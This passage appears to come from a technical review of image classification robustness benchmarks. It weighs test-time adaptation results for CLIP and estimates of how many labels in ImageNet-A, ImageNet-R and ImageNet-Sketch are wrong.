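ZERO makes many altered views of each image, keeps the ones on which CLIP is most confident and takes their most common prediction, without tuning anything. It beats TPT by 4 points on ImageNet-A and about matches it on the other two sets, so TPT's gain probably comes largely from the extra views. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues found that using more views raised TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points. Going from 1 tuning step to 20 added about 4 points but took 15 times as long.

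Some of the other gains are small or don't hold across tests. BCA, which updates its representation of each class as it processes the images, gains 8.2 points on ImageNet-A but loses 10.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. Panda gains 0.41 points on ImageNet-A, or 31 photographs. That would exceed the 95% margin only if there were fewer than about 250 photographs that one of Panda and untouched CLIP got right and the other got wrong. The starting score also matches that of CLIP with a single caption. With 80 captions, untouched CLIP gets 49.89% on ImageNet-A, and 11 of the 23 methods score below that.

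### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Label errors don't average out when a test gets larger. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators, who could consult model suggestions. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found objects from more than one class in a third of the images.

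They then estimated the label errors in the shifted tests without relabelling them, using images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet photographs of ImageNet-A's classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNet-A itself, the models agreed on 3,541 photographs, and their answer differed from the label for 14.80% of them. If the extra 12.23 percentage points are due to wrong labels, 433 of these photographs are mislabelled.

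| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 (5.6%) |

Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds because the count leaves out images on which the models disagree. But the method assumes the two models share mistakes no more often on the shifted images than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for tests made of difficult or unfamiliar pictures, so the true number could be lower than the supposed bound.

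A direct check of ImageNet-A gives a somewhat higher figure. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), one annotator examined 200 of its photographs without seeing any model's answers. The annotator found 60 too unclear to decide and judged 10% of the other 140 mislabelled (95% interval 5% to 16%). Counting the unclear photographs as all correct or all mislabelled gives a range of 7% to 37%. Two AI models also checked a larger sample, but they jointly caught only one of the errors the annotator found, so an automatic audit alone could have greatly understated the error rate.

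Adversarial filtering keeps images that a classifier gets wrong, so it tends to collect label errors, because a correct prediction counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, of which 6.5% had wrong labels. The filter kept 2.3% of the photographs, and 24.1% of those had wrong labels. The released ImageNet-A seems to have a label error rate no higher than ImageNet's own. The students who picked its photographs by hand probably removed many of the errors.

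If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a model that always names the object correctly would score about 90%. The largest Perception Encoder scores 92.6%, so either the true error rate is closer to the bottom of the interval or the model matches some of the wrong labels. Such matches occurred on the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, where 13% of the best model's answers marked correct named a class that, according to the new labels, wasn't in the picture. Gains above about 90% on ImageNet-A are therefore hard to interpret without checking the photographs involved.

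By these estimates, models have more room to improve on the other two sets. A perfect model would score about 98.5% on ImageNet-R, 2 points above the best models, and about 94% on ImageNet-Sketch, where the best score in the earlier comparison was 77.6%. Wrong labels could explain up to a quarter of that model's mistakes on sketches. They are probably more common among the sketches that are hardest for strong models. The annotator judged 34% of the sketches in ImageNet-Hard mislabelled, but that set includes only sketches that CLIP failed to classify at any zoom level.

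Wrong labels can also favour fine-tuned models. EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's labels, scores 91.33% on the original labels, 4.6 points above the largest SigLIP 2. On the labels corrected by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02's score barely changes while SigLIP 2's rises, and the lead shrinks to 2.4 points. Training on ImageNet apparently teaches a model some of the labellers' mistakes. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet may gain accuracy on ImageNetV2 in the same way, but the effect should be weaker on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, whose labels come from other sources.
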